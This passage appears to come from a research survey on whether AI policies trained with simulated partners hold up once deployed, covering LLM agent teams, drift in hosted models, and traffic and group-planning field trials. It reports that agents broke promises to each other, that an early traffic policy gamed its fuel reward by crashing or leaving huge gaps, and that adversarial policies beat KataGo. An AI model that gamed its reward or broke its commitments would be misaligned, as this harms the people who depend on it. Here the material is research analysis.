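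Messaging made almost no difference to success. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without it. Messages reduced conflicts between the agents' edits, but avoiding conflicts did not guarantee a working program. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the merged program failed. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other proceeded as if that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, agents broke their promises. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication failed, for example because questions went unanswered.

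Pairs that started with a plan had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of cases, against 51.5 per cent for other pairs. This comparison may overstate the value of planning, since agents that plan first may also be better in other ways. Adding agents lowered the success rate on a subset of 46 tasks, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

The comparison with a single agent is rather harsh, because that agent knows both features and can see all its earlier edits, while each member of a pair has to trust what the other reports. Human programmers can usually look at each other's code. Some of the loss therefore comes from the separate workspaces, and letting the agents inspect each other's changes might recover part of it. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may also coordinate better.

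### Why identical calls can give different answers

Setting a language model's temperature to zero ought to make its answers repeatable. On a shared server, it often doesn't.

The reason is rounding. A computer that kept only four digits would calculate 1000 + 0.4 as 1000, so adding 0.4 twice would still give 1000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1001. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. A shared server processes requests from many customers in groups, and the size of the group can change this order. The resulting differences are tiny, but if "accept" and "decline" are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model writes.

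If this changed one word in a thousand, a 300-word reply would match an earlier reply word for word 74 per cent of the time, and a conversation with ten such replies would match only 5 per cent of the time. Most changes would be harmless, but each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference can grow.

Some providers also let customers fix the seed that controls a model's random choice of words. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that a fixed seed or zero temperature can reduce variation within one version of a model, but that neither guarantees the provider will still serve that version tomorrow.

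A transfer gap can appear if the training partner varies less between calls than the real one. Zeng and colleagues' agent, for example, deteriorated on the benchmark after training with a low-temperature customer. Variation between calls does not create a gap by itself, because the expected return J(π,σ) already averages over the partner's random choices.

The variation also makes tests harder to interpret. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test the next. They suggest the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but chance is an equally good explanation. A prompt that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will pass one day and fail the next in 16 per cent of cases.

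### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can change a hosted model. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example by altering the servers, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model, replaces it or redirects its name to a successor.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou provided an early example by comparing GPT-4's answers from March and June 2023. According to Chishti and colleagues, the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent. This measure is strict, since a line of explanation around correct code is enough to stop it running. But another agent that expected only code would have failed for the same reason.

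Faults in serving can have similar effects. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's post-mortem of problems in August 2025, which describes three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 although its API had not changed. One misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests, and another inserted stray characters into replies. If each request had independently faced a 16 per cent risk, 83 per cent of ten-request conversations would have had at least one misrouted. If the misrouting had instead clustered on certain customers, it would have affected fewer conversations, but each of those more often.

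More recently, Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), but no individual change remained significant after a correction for multiple tests that treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent units. The evidence supports a change in the overall pattern, but it cannot show whether OpenAI served the model differently or replaced it.

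Product drift is easier to see. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired their models used in the first test, and the cloud service Facchini used for DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer offered the same kind of access to it. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model's successor may respond to different things. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed to invest in founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than in others, and offered them about 30,000 euros more when it invested. With DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the gap in how often it invested grew to 33 points, while the gap in the amount shrank to about 9,000 euros. An agent that had learned to mention a founder's degree only when negotiating the amount would now mention it too late to influence the decision to invest.

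Providers do not always give enough notice of such changes. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice for their main models, but each gave three months in the two cases Facchini could check. None of the contracts in the study guarantees a stable model. A caller may also miss an announced change. For example, DeepSeek has served several models under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, which Abraham and Bucknall traced through its changelog.

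### Measuring drift

To look for drift, a developer can send a fixed set of test requests on two dates and count how many outcomes differ. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give this statistic for successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here x is a request from the test set, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes of that request with the two versions, or on the two dates. For a buying agent, the outcome might be acceptance, refusal or a counter-offer.

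The statistic D needs a baseline, because a partner that varies between calls will sometimes give different answers even when nothing has changed. If a buyer accepts each test offer with probability 0.7, two calls with the same offer will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time. If the probability then falls to 0.6, D rises only to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46 per cent. Distinguishing 46 from 42 per cent would take about 2,400 pairs of calls to estimate each rate.

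The statistic works much better with a consistent buyer. If the buyer always accepts the same 70 per cent of offers, D is zero until the buyer's decisions change. It rises to 10 per cent if the buyer starts refusing a tenth of all offers. Sending the whole test set twice on the first date shows how consistent the buyer is.

With a variable buyer, it is more efficient to compare acceptance rates directly. The number of calls needed on each date is approximately

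n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, n = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353.

| Fall in acceptance rate | Calls needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 90 |
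| 70% to 60% | 353 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,372 |

This assumes the calls are independent. If a developer sends 10 offers 35 times each, the result mostly describes those 10 offers. In Facchini's data, the fall in GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities was significant when the analysis treated each call separately (p = 0.029) but not when it grouped calls by founder name (p = 0.585). A weekly test at the 5 per cent level would also produce two or three false alarms a year even if the partner never changed.

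The acceptance rate and D each miss some changes. If a consistent buyer switched from accepting to refusing on 10 per cent of all offers, and from refusing to accepting on another 10 per cent, its acceptance rate would stay the same but D would be 20 per cent. D misses changes within one type of outcome, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. In Facchini's calls, GPT-4.1 chose to invest every time in both years, so D for that decision was zero, but the average amount fell by 4.7 per cent and the model's preferences among founders shifted.

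### What pinning and regression tests miss

Developers can guard against some changes to a model by pinning it, which means calling a dated version instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to another version. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, all of which offer dated or otherwise versioned names. Only five document versions that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of the version each general name currently points to. None lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents.

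Pinning a model version protects against redirected names until the provider retires that version, but it offers little protection against version drift. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a pinned model will stay the same, according to Facchini, but that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI states that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output.

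A developer can pin only the models they call themselves. If the partner belongs to another firm, that firm chooses the version and can also rewrite the partner's instructions or give it new tools. The developer's pinned test copy will not reflect those changes.

Regression tests rerun a fixed set of requests to check that existing behaviour still works. Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping the tests by the kind of failure that matters, setting a separate pass mark for each group, and reviewing any update that fails in a group before adopting it. In their small trial, outputs changed most between models on tasks that required structured output, while the database and login functions stayed stable. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. An average over all the tasks could have hidden these failures. An extra layer can prevent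 an agent that reads a partner's offers automatically from finding any offer.

However, the tests cover only the situations the developer thought to include. Tests that use single requests also miss problems that build up over a negotiation. When another firm owns the partner, the developer cannot approve or block updates and can only detect the change and adapt to it, perhaps by switching to a more cautious policy.

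Real encounters can help here, but their results are ambiguous. A falling acceptance rate may come from a change in the partner, the market or the developer's own policy. The developer can narrow down the cause by keeping an older policy running in a small, random share of negotiations. If both policies do worse than before, the cause is probably external, but if only the new one does worse, the policy update is the more likely cause. However, legal terms may limit testing of someone else's model. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses.

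### Refused, delayed and lost replies

A simulated partner nearly always replies, but a hosted model may refuse a request, exceed a usage limit, time out or stop mid-sentence. If only 2 per cent of calls fail, 18 per cent of ten-call conversations contain at least one failure. A policy trained without missing replies has had no chance to learn how to handle them.

Retrying a failed request solves many of these problems. If each attempt fails independently 2 per cent of the time, three attempts would all fail only eight times in a million. But failures often happen together. Facchini's timeline shows that Anthropic's Claude Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, when quick retries would not have helped. Fable 5 then returned with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, so a partner built on it might have refused different requests than before.

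Retries are risky when a message triggers an action. If a buying agent accepts an offer but its reply gets lost, the seller's agent receives no answer. Sending the offer again could lead to two orders, unless both attempts carry the same order number and the buyer's system recognises the duplicate.

Failed calls can also distort a test. Suppose 1,000 negotiations include 100 that break off for technical reasons and 630 that end in a deal. The success rate is 63 per cent, but discarding the broken negotiations raises it to 70 per cent. The discarded cases may also be atypical. In Facchini's study, 251 of about 248,400 replies were not in the required format. The malformed replies from Claude clustered around certain founder profiles and times of day, so excluding them would have biased the results. The effect was tiny there, but it could be large with a partner that often fails on difficult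 requests.

Delays matter most when both agents keep working while they wait. In CooperBench, some messages arrived too late to affect the partner's decision, much as late actions disrupted Zhao and colleagues' robot teams. In one conversation, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer, and both continued with assumptions that might be incompatible. Response times can also vary widely within a single service. During one of Facchini's runs with Claude, the first five rounds of calls took 48 minutes and the next twenty took 18, a tenfold difference in time per round.

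Developers can add failures to the training simulator, as Liu and colleagues recommend for tools that time out. But random disruption may not help much, judging by the results for the robot teams and for Bao and colleagues' agents. If developers recorded when real calls fail and for how long, the simulator could at least reproduce failures that come in clusters. Training also has to reward useful responses to failures, such as saving the state of a negotiation so that it can resume later.

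### Workflows that carried over to other models

There is also evidence of successful transfer between hosted models. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to design a workflow for each question. A workflow is a network of steps in which a language model writes or improves an answer. Given the question and the workflow so far, the policy chooses which steps to add from ten types. Each choice earns a reward based on how much the new steps improve the answer, minus a small penalty for the computation used.

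GPT-4o mini carried out all the steps during training. Training was cheap enough to use the real hosted model. For one set of maths problems, it made six passes over 210 questions, which took at most 1,260 workflow runs.

Xu and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra carry out the steps instead. They compared five methods on benchmarks for maths, general questions and programming. Their policy came first on all three benchmarks with each of the three models, and the other methods kept largely the same order. In this setting, a developer could choose a method with a cheap model and expect the choice to hold with a stronger one.

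The result is about how the methods rank, though, and every method's score could rise or fall without changing the order. A workflow that suits a weak model may also waste money with a strong one that answers correctly in the first step. The choice of benchmarks makes a stable ranking more likely too, because Xu and colleagues picked these three from six partly for their agreement with the overall ranking.

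The models in these workflows were also unusually easy partners. They had no competing objectives, they followed the policy's instructions, and each question had a reference answer. A step that checks a calculation is useful with almost any competent model, but a pricing policy tuned to the most that one buyer will pay can easily break when the model changes.

Phan and colleagues' agents come closer to facing an unfamiliar partner, since they trained with one simulator and then worked with nine other language models. But those models were playing users in a benchmark. None of the studies discussed so far trains a policy in simulation and then tests it with another firm's deployed agent, which would have its own instructions, tools and interests. Results from workflows and simulated users are therefore weak evidence of how a trained negotiator would perform against a real company's buying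 agent.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a sales agent with several hosted buyers and test it with others that firms use, letting each side open half of the negotiations. Repeating the test a few months later with the same sales agent would show how much of its performance it keeps after its partners change.

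## How people respond to a deployed policy

People often change their behaviour because of a deployed policy, whereas a provider usually updates a hosted model for reasons unrelated to any one policy that interacts with it. People learn the policy's habits and form an opinion of it, and then they may ignore it or take advantage of it. A simulator that reproduces past behaviour perfectly can still fail, because it models people who had not yet interacted with the policy.

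Suppose a delivery robot always stops when a pedestrian steps in front of it. It passes 40 pedestrians on each trip, and 5 per cent of the people in its training recordings step out. If each stop takes ten seconds, the robot loses 20 seconds a trip, both in simulation and in its first month of service. Then local people learn that it always gives way, 30 per cent of them step out, and the robot loses two minutes a trip, so the simulated estimate no longer holds.

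A partner follows policy σ_n at the nth encounter with the deployed policy π. A simulator fitted to people who are new to π estimates J(π,σ₁), but the developer cares about the average of J(π,σ_n) over the period of use. After the first encounter, σ_n depends on what π did in earlier encounters.

People sometimes adapt to a policy within a single episode, as when a driver stops listening to advice that has just proved useless. They also adapt over repeated encounters, as Carroll and colleagues' participants did when they learned to stay out of the self-play agent's way in Overcooked. The user population can change too, because people pass on tricks and dissatisfied users leave. If 30 of 100 users dislike an agent and stop using it, the satisfaction rate among current users rises from 70 to 100 per cent without any improvement in the agent. Most experiments with human partners last minutes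 or hours, so they show little beyond adaptation within an episode.

### Scores and preferences

People may not want to keep working with a partner that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with two artificial partners without telling them which was which. One was an Other-Play agent, trained to avoid the private conventions that agents develop in ordinary self-play. The other, SmartBot, followed rules written by a person. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every subjective measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood it.

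The study had only 29 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference in scores. The evidence for the preference is stronger, and a developer who looked only at scores would have had no reason to expect it.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 participants play with agents in a two-player game where each player could gain at the other's expense. How warm and competent an agent seemed predicted participants' preferences beyond what its performance explained. When participants could choose between playing another round with the same agent and playing alone, these impressions predicted their choice better than the agent's performance did.

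Scores and ratings often agree, as they mostly did in Liang and colleagues' Overcooked study. But people who are free to leave may quit if a policy annoys them, and the policy can't score after that.

### A Go program that people learned to beat

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the group, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late to save.

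People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. The adversary needed many games to find the weakness, but other players could use it once the researchers had described it. An exploit can therefore spread through a population even if hardly anyone could have found it alone.

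Self-play rarely produces such positions, because nothing leads a copy of KataGo to steer toward them. KataGo is very strong against ordinary opponents, but its losses show that its training had not reached the equilibrium that would have protected it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three later defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring-shaped trap. Fixing each exploit after people find it may therefore leave a policy open to new ones.

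### Planners for groups of people

Simulation has worked better for choosing the rules under which people interact. In *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) studied an investment game in which four players started with unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which then grew. The policy divided the proceeds among the players.

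The researchers first trained neural networks to contribute and vote like recorded human players. They then used reinforcement learning to find a division rule that these simulated players would vote for. New groups of people played under the learned rule and under a rule designed by people, such as equal shares or payment in proportion to each player's contribution, and then voted between the two. The learned rule won the majority vote. It reduced the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed a small part of what they had.

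The vote makes people's preferences part of the training objective, so a rule that raised total income but seemed unfair would have scored badly. It also gives the experiment a fair baseline, because the same people experienced both rules.

A later study by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Promote Sustainable Human Behaviour on a Common Pool Resource Problem*, used a pool that the players had to sustain. Each player received part of the pool and could return it with interest or keep it. A planner trained with simulated players, again neural networks fitted to human play, produced a larger surplus for real groups than two simpler rules, one that gave to everyone regardless of their behaviour and one that rewarded people who returned more. The planner gave generously when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who had kept the money.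 The researchers then wrote a simple, explainable rule based on the planner's behaviour, and this rule performed about as well and was more popular.

In *Scaffolding Cooperation in Human Groups with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner to recommend which members of a group should be connected. Each person chose whether to pay to help the people they were connected to. The planner learned on simulated groups and then worked with 208 people in 13 groups of 16, who played for real money. By the end, 77.7 per cent of their choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8 per cent in 11 groups whose connections never changed. The researchers also tested earlier strategies, which separate uncooperative players from the rest, on 24 groups. The learned planner instead placed such players in small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, which encouraged them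 to cooperate.

These planners are among the clearest successes of training with simulated people. They kept working after people began responding to them, at least within a single game. But people who met the same planner every week might learn, for example, that acting selfishly for a while gets them more cooperative neighbours.

### Smoothing traffic on Interstate 24

The largest test on a public road took place near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. In dense traffic, one driver's braking can grow into a wave that makes cars further back stop and start. A car that leaves a larger gap and changes speed gently can absorb part of the wave. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to do this and put it into 100 Nissan Rogues, each with a person at the wheel.

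The researchers used a simple one-lane simulator. The first car replayed a real drive recorded on the same road, and the policy's car followed it. Behind the policy's car were 24 simulated human drivers. A standard formula set each driver's acceleration from the car's speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. The researchers chose the formula's parameters so that small disturbances would grow into waves, as they do in real traffic.

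The reward favoured low fuel use, and early versions of the policy exploited it by crashing or leaving huge gaps. Rewarding low fuel use across the whole line of cars and training over longer episodes stopped the crashes. A penalty for large gaps and information about traffic further ahead helped reduce the gaps to a reasonable size.

The deployed policy set the top speed for the car's own cruise control and chose one of three following gaps, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The manufacturer's system controlled acceleration and braking, and kept its usual safety functions. After complaints from drivers, the team kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

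In simulations where 4 per cent of cars used the policy, average fuel economy in stop-and-go waves rose from 37.9 miles per gallon to between 46.0 and 49.2, depending on the source of the recommended speeds. It rose only from 33.6 to 34.6 at a bottleneck and did not change in free-flowing traffic.

The road test could not check these figures directly because nobody could observe the same mornings without the policy. Cameras along 4.2 miles of road recorded about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning, but Jang and colleagues rejected a comparison between days because traffic varied too much. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on the Tuesday, and server problems affected the Wednesday and Thursday runs.

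They instead compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest car using the policy. Vehicles close behind one had less variable speeds and lower fuel consumption than those further back. On the Friday, they also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic, using the determinant of the covariance matrix. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 metres and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres. Its square root is proportional to the area that the scatter covers, so that area was about 16 per cent smaller for the closer group.

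This pattern fits a smoothing effect but has other possible explanations. Cars bunch together in congestion, so vehicles near an equipped car are more likely to be in slow, dense traffic, and they did drive more slowly on average. Fuel use was also reported per unit of time, and a slow car can burn less fuel per minute but more per mile. Randomly switching the policy on and off over many mornings would have provided a fair baseline, but the test lasted only a week.

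The test shows that a policy trained with very simple simulated drivers can run in ordinary traffic, but how much fuel it saved remains uncertain.

Other drivers can also move into the larger gaps. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simulation with a related policy that controls acceleration directly. On the recording with the most potential for smoothing, the policy raised fuel economy by 20.0 per cent when nobody could change lanes and by 15.4 per cent when drivers could cut in. On another recording, lane changing reduced the gain from 17.1 to 8.4 per cent. But on the two calmest recordings, it increased the gain.

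The lane-changing model came from recorded traffic and depended on the size of the gap and the speed of the car in front. Drivers in the model could not learn that certain cars always leave room. If such cars became common and easy to recognise, people might cut in more often than the recordings suggest.

### Speed limits set by a learned policy

A second system on Interstate 24 influences drivers through speed limits shown on electronic signs. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 67 gantries along 17 miles of the road, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. The limit on each gantry can change every 30 seconds. The policy went live on 8 March 2024.

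The researchers used a commercial traffic simulator to train one policy shared by all eight gantries on a seven-mile section. The policy set each gantry's limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, based on the limit at the next gantry downstream and the traffic at that gantry and the one upstream. The reward favoured limits that slowed drivers gradually before a queue and discouraged needlessly low ones. The researchers assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, so the policy could not learn to depend on obedience.

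Before any limit reaches a sign, a series of rules checks it:

- A mask removes any choice more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream, so drivers never face a sudden drop.
- In some situations, another rule replaces the policy's choice with a limit close to the actual speed of traffic.
- No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
- A single sign may not show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it.

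Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controls the signs without intervention up to 98 per cent of the time. That figure covers the whole day and excludes ten gantries with lower legal limits. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when control mattered most, it falls to 86.6 per cent, so the rules changed about one decision in seven. The figure also includes choices the policy made after the mask had removed the forbidden options.

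The evaluation measures how often the policy satisfied the rules, which is weak evidence of its effect on traffic. A policy that always copied the current traffic speed might score well too. The researchers found that road and simulated sensor readings differed more from each other than readings within either set did, and they call the policy robust because it still needed few corrections. But they report no change in crashes, travel times or drivers' obedience.

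The algorithm that previously controlled the signs could have served as a fair baseline. Alternating it with the learned policy by week would have shown whether the learned policy was better. The evidence so far shows that the system can run continuously and satisfy the road authority's rules. Those rules may also limit its benefits, since signs that must post speeds close to current traffic speeds can do little to break up a traffic wave.

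### Advice that drivers may not follow

Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied drivers' compliance more directly in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*. Their policies advise a single driver what speed to hold for the next 5, 7 or 10 seconds, to smooth traffic for everyone on a circular road with 40 cars.

An earlier method had assumed that drivers do exactly what the policy advises. Hasan and colleagues trained new policies with a simulated driver who is slow to react and imprecise:

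speed at time t = advice at time t − d + m + k

The delay d is between 2 and 6 seconds. The offset m represents a habit of driving up to 7.5 metres per second faster or slower than advised, and k is random variation. The new policies adjust the earlier method's advice. Their reward depends on the speed and spacing of all the cars and the size of each change in advice. One version also estimates the driver's habits from recent driving.

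Sixteen people then tried each policy in a driving simulator, surrounded by simulated cars. The table shows the advised car's average speed in metres per second, where higher is better, and a standard usability score out of 100.

| Advice lasts | Policy | Simulated driver | Real driver | Gap | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Earlier method | 7.29 | 6.33 | 0.96 | 48.0 |
| 5 seconds | New | 7.86 | 7.31 | 0.55 | 48.0 |
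| 5 seconds | New, personalised | 7.70 | 6.52 | 1.18 | 45.0 |
| 7 seconds | Earlier method | 6.98 | 5.55 | 1.43 | 61.6 |
| 7 seconds | New | 7.71 | 6.88 | 0.83 | 60.2 |
| 7 seconds | New, personalised | 7.55 | 6.72 | 0.83 | 56.5 |
| 10 seconds | Earlier method | 6.39 | 5.01 | 1.38 | 65.5 |
| 10 seconds | New | 7.62 | 6.75 | 0.87 | 72.5 |
| 10 seconds | New, personalised | 7.80 | 7.05 | 0.75 | 71.7 |

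Every policy did worse with real drivers, but the new policy without personalisation always had a smaller gap and a higher speed than the earlier method. The realistic simulated driver probably helped, but the new reward may have helped too, and this comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The paper claims improvements of 17 to 40 per cent on a measure that combines speed and steadiness, but the personalised policy with five-second advice improved by only 4 per cent.

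The policy that produced the fastest traffic was among the least usable. It changed its advice every five seconds, which gave drivers too little time to react. Traffic was 8 per cent slower under a new policy that changed its advice every ten seconds, but that policy scored 24 points higher for usability. If annoyed drivers switched off the five-second system, the slower policy could easily improve traffic more.

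Participants' comments explain some of the disobedience. One drove faster than advised because the advice seemed too slow. Large jumps in the advice made people want to ignore the policy, and one person worried that their own slow driving was causing the congestion. The simulated driver does not model these reactions, since its offset stays the same however unreasonable the advice is.

Hasan and colleagues also told participants to try their best to follow the advice unless it seemed unsafe. Commuters in a hurry would probably follow it less closely, and a series of trials of up to five minutes each cannot show whether they would still use the system after a month.

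### What the successes have in common

Most of the successful policies choose from a small set of familiar actions, such as a speed limit or a cruise-control setting. This limits the harm a bad decision can do and spares people from interpreting strange behaviour. But a small set of actions is not enough to ensure coordination, since agents from separate self-play runs still fail to coordinate in the lever game, which has only ten actions.

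Many of the successes also depend on the combined behaviour of a group. Suppose the simulator's errors in predicting each person's rate of cooperation have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the error in the average for a group of 16 has a standard deviation of only 5 points. Averaging cannot remove a shared error, such as every real driver braking later than the simulated ones. The driving-advice study also had some success with one real driver at a time.

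Human data clearly helped Koster and colleagues, whose simulated players learned from recorded groups. In the Interstate 24 simulations, only the lead car replayed human driving, and the drivers behind it followed a formula. The speed-limit policy used a general traffic simulator and a guess about how well drivers would obey. Human data therefore does not seem essential when the task needs only a rough model of people. More realistic simulated drivers, such as those Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained with human data, might still improve the traffic policies.

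Safety layers made both road deployments acceptable to the people responsible for them. The group experiments succeeded without comparable layers, so safety layers do not explain transfer in general. They also make results harder to interpret, because good behaviour may come from their rules rather than the policy.

The evidence for repeated pilots is stronger. Before the 100-car test, the Interstate 24 team had tried four cars on the same road, and during the test week they ran small experimental groups alongside the main fleet. These trials exposed faults that could not appear in the simulator, such as a car in stationary traffic misjudging its direction. The speed-limit team ran its policy on live sensor data before letting it control the signs. Hasan and colleagues learned partly from a three-person pilot that drivers could not hold an exact speed, so they made the display show a range.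 Still, no study compared development with and without pilots, and failed projects may have run them too.

The best explanation may be that these policies require little of people. A driver behind a smoothing car only has to follow it as usual. Members of McKee and colleagues' groups could respond to their neighbours without knowing why the planner had connected them. In Hanabi, by contrast, the person and the agent each have to work out what the other's hints mean.
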